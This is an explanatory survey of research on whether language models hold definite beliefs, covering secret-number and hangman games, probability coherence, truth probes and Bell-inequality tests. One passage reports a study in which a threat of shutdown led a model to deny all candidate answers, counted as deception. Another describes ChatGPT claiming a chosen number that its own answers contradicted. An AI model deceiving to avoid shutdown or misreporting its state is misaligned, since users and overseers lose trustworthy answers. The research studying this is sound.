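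Even a perfect score of 1 wouldn't prove that a model had chosen a number. People asked for a number from 1 to 10 often say 7, and most of the models that ever answered yes favoured 7 too. A model that had only learned this habit would score 1 by answering yes to 7 and no to everything else. Researchers could ask further questions, such as whether the number is even or greater than 5, but answers that fit 7 might come from the same habit. To show that the model had made a choice, researchers would have to find the 7 in its activations before the question and show that changing it changes the answers.

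A sum near 0 is ambiguous as well, because a model might have chosen 7 but tend to answer "no" to any question. Huang and colleagues suggest a model might do this because any one guess has only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, so "no" is usually the safer prediction. Researchers could measure this tendency by writing the number into the instructions and asking the same ten questions. If the model still answered "no" for that number, its sum near 0 would not be evidence about whether it had made a choice.

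### Contradictions in longer games

Huang and colleagues also asked models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. A game ended in a contradiction when none of the 60 objects on the researchers' list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its 200 games without a contradiction. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in every game, after about 41 questions on average.

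The researchers blame the lack of a stored object. A player with an object in mind makes one comparison per question, but a player without one has to check each reply against all the earlier answers. Their own control experiments weaken this explanation:

| Extra help for GPT-4o | Average questions before a contradiction | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 13.5% |
| Correct rankings of the objects by size, weight and so on | 55 | 3.0% |
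| The name of its object at every question | 68 | 21.0% |
| Both | 88 | 27.5% |

With both kinds of help, GPT-4o had nothing to remember, yet it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Errors in comparing objects could therefore explain many of the contradictions.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked for the secret after every turn, using a side copy of the conversation that didn't affect the main one. GPT-4o's reported number changed on 43% of turns and at least once in every game, although another model detected no contradictions in its answers. Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as shifts in the model's internal belief about its target.

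Shkolnikov objects that asking for the secret number adds text and creates a new state, so the reply may not report a belief the model already held. In Shkolnikov's version of the experiment, the reported number kept changing when the prompt only told the model to choose one, but almost never changed when the prompt supplied the number. This suggests that GPT-4o had no earlier belief about the target that could shift.

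### Hangman and private memory

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model that sees only the public conversation cannot properly host games like Hangman. Suppose the guesses so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The host must accept the letter if the secret is "jazz" and reject it if the secret is "fuzz". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model gives its possible replies the same probabilities, which can't be right for both words.

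The proof assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same conversation. A host that always uses "jazz" avoids the problem because its replies depend only on the public text and always fit one word. The player still can't deduce that word from the rules. To be less predictable, a host could derive the word from the exact wording of the player's first message. The theorem therefore rules out a random choice that leaves no trace in the text, but not every hidden choice.

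In their experiments, four open-weight models hosted hangman and a medical training game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked whether it was each of five candidates, all compatible with the game so far. A model passed if it affirmed the secret it had revealed and no other candidate. These are the ranges of pass rates across the four models:

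| What the model could read | Hangman | Medical game |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning as well | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes that a fixed procedure has it rewrite every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The private notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the hidden reasoning needed. Four existing memory systems passed at most 14% of hangman games. These systems retrieve information from the public conversation, which doesn't contain the secret. Qwen3-32B passed at most 20% of the medical games with any method and often revealed the illness.

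When asked about candidate words in separate copies of a hangman conversation, GPT-OSS-120B often said yes to several, as if its word were both "jazz" and "fuzz". This failure looks like contradictory beliefs, but each question may have prompted a new answer. GPT-OSS-20B usually said no to every candidate, which could reflect a bias towards answering "no".

The results change when the model's choice is in the text. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play a similar game but write down their selected object in every reply. Without an incentive to lie, no model denied all the candidates. When the prompt included a threat to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied them all in 42% of games, which the researchers count as deception. But the model wrote down its object again in each copy of the conversation, so it could have switched objects before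 answering no.

### A consistent host with no secret

A host can give perfectly consistent answers without ever choosing anything. Suppose that it answers each question as if it were drawing a number at random from those that still fit. Asked whether its number from 1 to 10 is greater than 5, it says yes half the time. If it has said yes and the next question is whether the number is even, it says yes with a probability of 3/5, because three of the five remaining numbers are even. The probability of two yeses is

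0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

An honest host that picked a number at the start would also say yes twice with a probability of 0.3, since three of the ten numbers are both even and greater than 5. Kocakir and Ugurdag call the host without a number a "superposition host" and show that its games have the same distribution as an honest host's, so it can't be detected from finished games, however many there are. Regenerating the last reply could expose it, because an honest host that remembered its number would name the same one again.

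Real assistants fall far short of this ideal. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken assistant, as the host. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. A program tracked which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted the answers.

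In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number, but its answers contradicted each other by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT named one in four games, and each number contradicted most of its answers in that game. In the other game, it said it had forgotten.

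Small error rates add up over a game. In simulations, a host that took the history into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a separate program should pick the number and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the program would publish a code computed from the number and some random data. At the end, the player could use the code to check that the number had never changed.

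### Hidden reasoning

Shanahan and colleagues noted that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its object in a monologue hidden from the user. Reasoning models write this kind of text before they answer, but not every service keeps it. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, models such as o3 and o4-mini lose their reasoning after each turn. If such a model picks a number in its reasoning, it has made a real choice, but it can no longer see that number when the user asks the next question.

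Some newer models can keep their reasoning into later turns. OpenAI offers a setting for this on models that support it. Anthropic's *Context windows* states that Claude Opus 4.5, later Opus models and Claude Fable 5 keep their reasoning by default, while the service removes it for all Haiku models. When the reasoning is kept, two games with the same visible conversation can have different secrets, because the program draws the reasoning at random. The model must still write its choice down.

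If a model starts reasoning only in its final reply, that reasoning is not evidence that it made a choice earlier. Huang and colleagues had models silently think of four numbers and follow the steps of a magic trick that guarantees the last number left equals one set aside earlier. The two numbers matched 26% of the time for the best model without written reasoning, and in all 150 trials for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. But DeepSeek-R1 could have invented four numbers when the final question arrived and worked through all the steps then.

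### "My number" and the capital of Australia

Suppose a model says it has thought of a number when it has not. When asked for the number, it gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.2. These probabilities are not credences about a hidden number, because there isn't one. Nor does the model believe that its number is both 6 and 7, because it has no belief about its number at all.

The capital of Australia doesn't depend on what a model chooses. A model can store this fact in its weights during training, so it doesn't need to write the fact down before using it in each conversation. A chatbot that reveals a new object each time the user regenerates its reply may still answer "Canberra" every time.

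## Whether one degree of belief fits all of a model's responses

A chatbot that always names Canberra as Australia's capital might still refuse a good bet on Canberra, or send a traveller to Sydney to see the national parliament. If it held contradictory beliefs about the capital, no single degree of belief would predict its answers, bets and decisions. Researchers have looked for such inconsistencies in models' stated probabilities, in their choices, and between their outputs and activations.

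### Probabilities that break the rules

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. One rule of probability is that

P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B)

In the models' answers, the left side of a rule tended to be larger than the right. The two sides were closer to equal when they had the same number of terms. People's answers show the same pattern. Larger models made smaller errors, but no model was fully coherent.

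A model's stated probabilities can be incoherent even when its credences are coherent. Zhu and Griffiths borrow a theory of human judgment in which people draw a few mental samples of an event and combine them with a prior expectation centred on 0.5. With eight samples and a prior that counts as two more, the average stated probability is 0.8 × credence + 0.1. Suppose the credences are 0.3 in A, 0.4 in "B and not A", and 0.7 in "A or B". These are coherent because the first two sum to the third. The stated probabilities will average 0.34, 0.42 and 0.66, so the first two sum to 0.76 instead of 0.66.

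On this theory, checking whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1 is a weak test. For example, credences of 0.3 and 0.7 would become 0.34 and 0.66, which still sum to 1.

Recent models pass that test but fail harder ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave each of seven models 1,590 prompts, each in a separate conversation. Probabilities that should have summed to 1, including those of a claim and its negation, typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models' probabilities were often incoherent when researchers collected them in separate conversations, but that stronger models' answers were mostly coherent within one conversation. Coherence within a conversation is less impressive, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit.

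The harder test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will stay open, and the model has to judge from the paper's record whether it is careful. In one of Potash's problems, the correct probability that the paper is careful is 0.258. The factory closes with a probability of 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is

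0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The model's direct answer should match the figure computed from its own answers to the other questions. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A direct answer of 0.40 would differ from 0.307 by 0.41 in log-odds. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Some problems came in three wordings, to separate noise from inconsistency that persists however the problem is worded. Gaps of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 average zero, so they look like noise. Gaps of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 would suggest persistent inconsistency.

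| Model | Average gap | Noise from rewording | Persistent gap | Persistent gap clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | Yes |

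(The persistent gap is a root mean square over a subset of the problems, so a few large errors can push it above the average gap.)

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's is mostly noise. Even Gemini's persistent gap needn't come from two beliefs. When the problem stated every number and had a simple structure, all seven models were nearly coherent. Gemini's average gap was 0.08 on fault diagnosis with evidence described only in words, but 0.64 on claims that combined several linked parts. This looks like trouble working out what the evidence implies, just as someone who adds up a bill twice and gets different totals has made an arithmetic mistake and doesn't believe both.

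A mismatch can also arise because the model answered a different question. In one problem, GLM had to work out how often batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged fast. Its answers to the component questions correctly implied 0.275, but its direct answer was 0.375, exactly the rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge fast.

### One hidden credence and sixteen questions

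If one degree of belief can produce incoherent numbers, a better test is whether one degree of belief can predict everything a model does about a claim. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder ran this test on nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), using three domains with 500 cases each. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

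For every case, the model answered 16 questions. One asked for a probability as a number, and two asked for a choice among five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a decision. In the medical domain, the model might have to do one of these:

- recommend a test if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise
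- decide on a test, given that missing a case costs 4 times as much as testing a healthy patient

All three require the same choice, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The researchers also used versions with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%, and one decision with no threshold.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden credence, z, and that the probability of a "yes" decision depends on it as follows:

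log-odds of "yes" = β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of the threshold)

They estimate the threshold and the steepness, β, separately for each question. Here is the probability of a "yes" if the threshold is 20%:

| Hidden credence | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The steeper the curve, the more the model's decisions depend on its credence, from barely at all to almost entirely. In the formula, a higher credence never makes "yes" less likely. Without some restriction like that, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour, and a good fit would mean little.

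The researchers fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The fit was much worse for weaker models, whose decisions depended only loosely on the hidden credence.

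For the strongest models, predictions also stayed accurate on kinds of question and domains that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Simply asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together.

If a model's bets drew on one belief about the patient and its stated probabilities on another, the stated probabilities would predict the bets poorly, and adding a second hidden number should improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder tested this for all 27 combinations of model and domain and found no detectable gain from adding a second number or from allowing more flexible curves.

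### Bets that don't match stated probabilities

Other researchers have reported that models' confidence doesn't match their actions. For example, a model might give an event a probability of 60% but decline a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. At that probability, the bet would gain 0.8 points on average.

On the single-credence approach, the model may have only one belief but require a higher credence before it accepts anything described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder found such framing effects in weaker models, which often needed a higher credence to bet than to make an equivalent decision, but found little of this in the strongest models. The effect is a defect in following instructions, or possibly caution about risk, but a single hidden credence still predicts which bets the model will accept.

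*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* provides a different check. If a stated belief contains everything the model used to decide, then among patients given the same probability of illness, the ones it chooses to test should be no more likely to be ill than the rest. If they are more likely to be ill, the model must have used information missing from its stated belief. The paper also notes that a model can pass this check without being coherent, because it could sincerely act on credences that break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder applied the check to the hidden credences and found only small violations in capable models.

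### What one number can miss

That last point limits what Smolin and Wilder's result can show about contradictory beliefs. None of the 16 medical questions asked how likely it was that the patient did *not* have the disease. Suppose a model had a credence of 0.9 that a patient was ill and, if asked, would have had a credence of 0.9 that the same patient was healthy. The questions would not have revealed the second credence. Even if one had asked for it, the hidden number would still fit as long as one credence rose or fell predictably with the other. The test is good at detecting separate beliefs that vary independently, but it can miss contradictory beliefs that vary together.

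Good average predictions could also hide rare conflicts. If a model contradicted itself about two patients in a hundred, the ranking would hardly suffer.

The questions were all binary and covered single decisions in three domains. They were also about uncertain cases rather than stored facts, and a model is more likely to have learned conflicting claims about a city than about a patient it has never encountered.

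The hidden credence also depends partly on the reasoning a model has just produced. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Predictions of the model's other responses improved when they used evidence from the same piece of reasoning. Two runs can therefore start from the same facts and reach different credences, each of which guides the later responses in that run.

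### The search for a truth direction

All of this evidence comes from what models write. If researchers could tell from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true, they could compare that with what the model writes.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method for finding such a reading without labelled examples. It trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives each statement a number from 0 to 1, here p and q, and training minimises

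(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises pairs that don't sum to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. A pair of 0.6 and 0.4 adds 0.16 to the loss, while 0.99 and 0.01 adds only 0.0001. The method therefore pushes the probe towards probabilities near 0 or 1 even if the model is uncertain.

It also can't test for contradictory beliefs, because the coherence of its readings comes from the training objective. A probe that scored both statements as 0.9 true would have a loss of 1.45, so training would steer it away from any representation in which the model treats both as true.

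Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers, which suggested that models sometimes represent a statement as true while writing that it is false. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations. The probes satisfied the training objective almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the objective as well as detecting truth does.

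Probes trained on labelled affirmative sentences had failed on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with negated sentences on another subject, but accuracy on the negated test sentences was still only 53% to 63%.

They also argue that an accurate probe might not measure the model's beliefs. An investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market could make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. Similarly, training rewards a probe for accuracy, so the probe may use information in the activations to reach a conclusion that the model itself never reaches.

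### When outputs and probes disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examines which kinds of disagreement between a model's outputs and probes on its activations account for the probes' higher accuracy. For the question "Is Sting a police officer?", for example, the model's output favoured "yes" but the probe favoured "no".

They sorted disagreements between the probe and the output by how confident each was. In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. (Farquhar and colleagues used the word differently, for answers that change with irrelevant details.) In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. They put the word in quotation marks because they make no claim about intent. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

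They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are old and small by current standards. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science exam questions | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| True or false claims | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

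On the first two sets, confident disagreements were rare. On the web questions, the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. In most disagreements, the output, the probe or both had low confidence. The probes' advantage came largely from better calibration.

Only the true-or-false claims produced many cases of "deception", and on those the outputs were barely better than chance. The researchers used a single prompt format and think a better one would probably change the results substantially. When they instead trained GPT2-XL on labelled questions, its outputs beat the original probe by 4.0 percentage points on these claims and by 6.9 on the science questions. An output close to chance is weak evidence of a belief, so its disagreement with the probe doesn't show that the model holds contradictory beliefs.

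A weighted average of the predictions from GPT-J's output and its probe got 90.5% of the science questions right, more than either alone. Each therefore drew on some information that the other missed, so the output wasn't just a distorted copy of what the probe read. Liu and colleagues attribute most disagreements between the two to different routes from the question to a prediction. Their explanation fits a model whose knowledge is poorly connected, but it isn't evidence that the model confidently holds both answers.

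### Truth probes since 2025

Later work partly explains the trouble with negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In layers 4 to 10 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified those sentences almost perfectly but got their negations backwards, so it would also classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

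A probe trained in the middle layers classified both affirmative and negated sentences well. The early layers seem to mix truth with whether the sentence contains a "not", and later processing separates the two. Someone who looked only at the early layers might mistakenly conclude that the model believes a contradiction.

The direction that separates true from false also depends on the prompt and the difficulty of the task. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the best direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the statements alone. A probe trained on counting how many of two cities were in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so information about truth was present, but the first probe's direction captured little of it.

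Other studies also report mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" and, less well, on those joined by "or". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transfer poorly from one task to another. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with only two categories, true and false, often assign one of them with high confidence to statements that are neither, and that probes with a third category do better.

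Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how stable truth judgments are in 16 models. They used invented statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which have no truth value. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with the invented statements relabelled as true. After retraining, 32.7% of all the true statements tested about word definitions were no longer classified as true, compared with 2.1% of those about city locations.

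Only the labels used to train the probe changed in this experiment, while the models' activations stayed the same. Dies and colleagues describe the changed classifications as beliefs that the model retracts, but a probe whose output can change this much without any change in the model isn't a reliable record of the model's beliefs. The experiment does show that invented definitions lie close to real ones in activation space. When statements from well-known fiction, which lie further away, were relabelled, only 4.1% of the true definitions stopped being classified as true.

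Another experiment added statements to the models' prompts. Without them, the models called only 61% of the true statements about cities true. With 100 invented statements about cities in the prompt, they stopped calling 36.3% of all the true statements true, which is more than half of those they had originally accepted. With 100 statements from fiction instead, the figure was 26.1%. The comparison prompt contained no extra statements, so part of the effect may come from any long and irrelevant preface. The 10-point difference between invented and fictional statements is better evidence that the content matters. Even so, a model that changes its answer after reading such statements need not hold both answers in either context.

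### Before a disagreement counts as two beliefs

Noise alone can make a model's output and a probe disagree often. Suppose a model internally represents each claim as either true or false, and the output and the probe each fail to match that representation 10% of the time, independently. The output and the probe will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of claims, even though the model has only one internal verdict on each. Researchers can estimate the noise by repeating and rewording the questions, as Potash did, and then look for disagreement beyond what noise would produce.

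Differences in framing can make a model's responses disagree however many times it is sampled. For example, a model may always require better odds when a decision is called a bet. Fitting a separate threshold for each kind of question, as Smolin and Wilder did, removes this cause of disagreement.

A faulty probe is just as consistent as a reliable one, so repeating the test will not expose it. A reliable probe must also classify negated and rephrased statements correctly, recognise statements that are neither true nor false, and work in more than one layer. Changing the activations it reads should also change what the model does. Otherwise, the probe may be consistently wrong. Liu and colleagues' confident disagreements met none of these conditions, and the internal confidence signals discussed earlier face the same problem.

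### Fragmented beliefs

Some philosophers explain inconsistency by suggesting that a person's beliefs may be divided into fragments. Each fragment is coherent in itself and guides the person in some situations but not others. This account requires neither a single degree of belief nor an active contradiction.

In 1982, David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he never used all three at once, because different sets of beliefs guided him on different occasions. When he noticed the conflict, he changed his mind about the directions.

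A model that has learned conflicting facts could be fragmented in this sense, like the model in the earlier example that favours Canberra in a quiz but not in a travel blog. A single credence halfway between the two would describe it badly in both settings. A second hidden number would help, but only if the test included both settings. Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions all came with the same description of the case and asked for careful judgment, so they may have drawn on a single fragment each time.

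The fragments might correspond to personas. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites the view that models learn truthful and untruthful personas from their training data, and that these help explain how truth-related behaviour carries over between contexts. If beliefs belong to personas, a conflict between two personas is not a contradiction, just as a disagreement between two people is not.

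This account risks explaining any set of answers, because it can add a new fragment for each answer that doesn't fit. To be testable, it has to specify in advance which contexts share a fragment. Researchers could estimate one credence from quiz questions and another from requests for travel writing, then check whether each predicts new answers and decisions in its own setting better than a single credence does. They would also need to rule out role-play.

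They could also ask for a travel blog that ends with a quiz, which would bring the fragments together, as Lewis eventually did with his own. If the model notices the conflict and settles on Canberra, its beliefs were at most fragmented. If it keeps treating both cities as the only capital, and plans the trip accordingly, it meets the strict definition of contradictory beliefs. Resolving the conflict doesn't change the model's weights, so unlike Lewis, it can start the next conversation with both fragments intact.

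## What Bell-inequality tests on language models show

A model with fragmented beliefs can be coherent in each setting even though no single set of beliefs fits every setting. Quantum physics has a similar pattern, called contextuality. Each measurement on a pair of particles has ordinary probabilities, but sometimes no single probability distribution covers all the measurements physicists could have made. Some researchers have reported contextuality in language models, and a few conclude that the models have a quantum structure. This conclusion is the most literal version of the superposition claim, in which a model would have no definite answer until someone asked, and the question would help create it.

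### Four questions and a limit of 2

The usual test is an inequality that the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published in 1969, known as CHSH. It builds on a 1964 result by John Bell. There are two sides, and in each run each side answers one of two questions: A or A′ on one side, B or B′ on the other. Every answer counts as +1 or −1. The correlation E for a pair of questions is the average product of the two answers, so it is 1 if they always match and −1 if they always differ. The test combines four correlations:

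S = E(A′, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A, B′) − E(A, B)

Suppose that all four answers exist in every run, whichever questions we ask. Call them a, a′, b and b′. The run then contributes

a′b′ + a′b + ab′ − ab = a′(b′ + b) + a(b′ − b)

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Every run therefore contributes 2 or −2, so the average must lie between −2 and 2. A joint probability distribution over the four answers only gives the frequency of each of the 16 combinations, so it obeys the same limit.

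Quantum theory allows S to reach 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments on entangled particles have measured values above 2. The highest mathematically possible value is 4, which occurs when the first three correlations are 1 and the last is −1.

In physics, an S above 2 is surprising because neither side's answer should depend on the question put to the other side. Physicists also take great care to make the choice of questions independent of the state of the particles.

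### Animals and their sounds

The best-known test on language was first run on people. In *Quantum structure in cognition*, Aerts and Sozzo (2011) asked 81 participants to pick a good example of "The Animal Acts". Each question combined one pair of animals (horse or bear, tiger or cat) with one pair of acts (growls or whinnies, snorts or meows). The first option in each pair counted as +1 and the second as −1, so "The Horse Whinnies" scored 1 × (−1) = −1. The result was S = 2.42.

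Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, gave the same choices to ChatGPT and Gemini. In a guided conversation, S was 4, the maximum, for both models. Each model then completed 81 rounds. With a prompt that encouraged imagination, S was 2.25 for ChatGPT and 2.12 for Gemini. With a neutral prompt, it was 3.09 for ChatGPT and 4 for Gemini.

They conclude that classical probability can't describe the answers and that concepts become entangled when they combine. They also call the code that models acquire in training "structurally quantum and not classical".

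### A lookup table that scores 4

ChatGPT's reasons for its choices in the guided conversation were less exotic. It picked "The Horse Whinnies" because horses are known for whinnying. A program with four stored lines could give the same answers:

| Animals offered | Sounds offered | Answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse or bear | Growls or whinnies | The horse whinnies | −1 |
| Horse or bear | Snorts or meows | The horse snorts | +1 |
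| Tiger or cat | Growls or whinnies | The tiger growls | +1 |
| Tiger or cat | Snorts or meows | The cat meows | +1 |

Its score is S = 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4, with no randomness and nothing quantum.

The program can do this because it receives both questions. Suppose it is split in two, so that one half receives only the animal question and the other only the sound question. The second half then has to choose between growls and whinnies without information about whether the animal is a horse or a tiger. If the halves always answer "horse", "tiger", "growls" and "snorts", all four products are 1 and S is 2. No other strategy gives a higher S, even if the halves share random numbers.

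Aerts and Sozzo made a similar comparison with their human data. They calculated what the correlations would be if two people chose separately, one picking an animal and the other a sound. For horse or bear with growls or whinnies, the correlation would be −0.002, compared with −0.78 when one person chose the whole phrase.

Sienicki (2026) objects in a comment on the 2025 paper that the usual reasoning from S above 2 doesn't apply, because the questions are part of the prompt and the model's internal state therefore depends on them. Sienicki also objects that the paper's first version described S = 4 as much stronger entanglement, although entangled particles can't produce a value above 2.83. The 81 rounds also weren't independent, since the models gave ten or eleven rounds of all four choices in a single reply.

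### When one answer depends on the other question

Dzhafarov and Kujala (2012) raised a related objection in *On selective influences, marginal selectivity, and Bell/CHSH inequalities*. They looked at the marginals, which are how often the human participants chose each animal regardless of the sound they paired it with. Participants chose the cat over the tiger 13.5% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but 76.6% when they were snorts and meows. So the sounds on offer influenced the choice of animal. That influence alone rules out the ordinary explanation that CHSH is meant to test, so S = 2.42 provides no further evidence against it.

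ChatGPT's marginals changed even more. Under the neutral prompt, it chose the cat 22% of the time with the first pair of sounds and 96% of the time with the second.

Aerts (2013), in *Quantum and Concept Combination, Entangled Measurements and Prototype Theory*, replied that changing marginals are a problem only in physics, where they might allow signals faster than light. He argued that a choice in the mind is a real process that takes time, so nothing forbids such changes there. His example is two vessels of clear water joined by a tube, holding 20 litres in total. At each vessel, an experimenter either siphons out the water and checks whether there are more than 10 litres, or takes a spoonful and checks whether it is transparent. If both siphon, only one can collect more than 10 litres, so the correlation is −1. If only one siphons, that person gets nearly all the water, and both answers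 are yes. If both take spoonfuls, both answers are again yes. Together, these correlations give S = 4.

Aerts regards the vessels as entangled in a broad sense, because the tube makes them a single system. But this means that two ordinary vessels joined by a tube can produce S = 4. If "entangled" covers connected vessels, finding entanglement in a language model is not evidence of quantum states.

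Aerts also argues that quantum mathematics can represent such data if the measurements are entangled, meaning that each pair of questions acts on the combination as a whole. Entangled measurements allow the mathematics to reproduce any four correlations, so a good fit is not evidence for the quantum description. Ordinary probability can also fit the data if it treats the choice of animal with one pair of sounds as a different variable from the choice with the other pair. This takes eight variables instead of four, and S above 2 rules out only the description with four.

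Dzhafarov and Kujala thought that a more general theory might still make S informative when marginals change. One such framework, called Contextuality-by-Default, raises the limit of 2 by the total shift in the marginals. For example, the average answer to "tiger or cat" moved from 0.73 to −0.53 in the human data, a shift of 1.26. Adding the shifts for all four choices gives these limits:

| Who answered | S | Total shift | Corrected limit |
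|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 | 3.78 | 5.78 |
| ChatGPT, imaginative prompt | 2.25 | 3.75 | 5.75 |
| ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 | 4.94 | 6.94 |

Two published frequencies for the neutral prompt seem to have been swapped, so the table uses the order that matches the published correlation. S can't exceed 4, so none of the results could have come near its limit.

Stable marginals wouldn't rule out a classical explanation either. A program that sees both questions could toss a coin to choose its first answer, then give the same second answer for three pairs of questions and the opposite one for A with B. Each answer would be +1 half the time, whatever the other question was, and S would still be 4.

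### Ambiguous words and separate models

In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) gave four model instances a sentence with two ambiguous words, such as "trunk" and "bow", and asked each instance what both words meant. They gave each instance a different persona, such as a surgeon or a bus driver, and used the personas in place of the questions A, A′, B and B′. Another model call matched each interpretation to one of two listed meanings, scored as +1 or −1. The correlation for two personas measured how often they agreed.

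| Trials in the run | S |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 and 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 and 2.44 |
| 20 | 2.32 and 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.33 |
| 200 | 1.83 |

Both extremes come from runs of only five trials, and the run with the most trials gave a value below 2. The average weighted by number of trials is 1.98. Agostino and colleagues caution that values above 2 could arise if one setting influenced the other's answers, but still conclude that a text has no meaning until someone interprets it.

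In a later, larger study, *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) ran about 32,700 trials on 32 models, with ten trials for each combination of words and settings. S exceeded 2 in 577 of 1,621 combinations and ranged from about 0.3 to 4.0. For every model, the most common values were close to 2.

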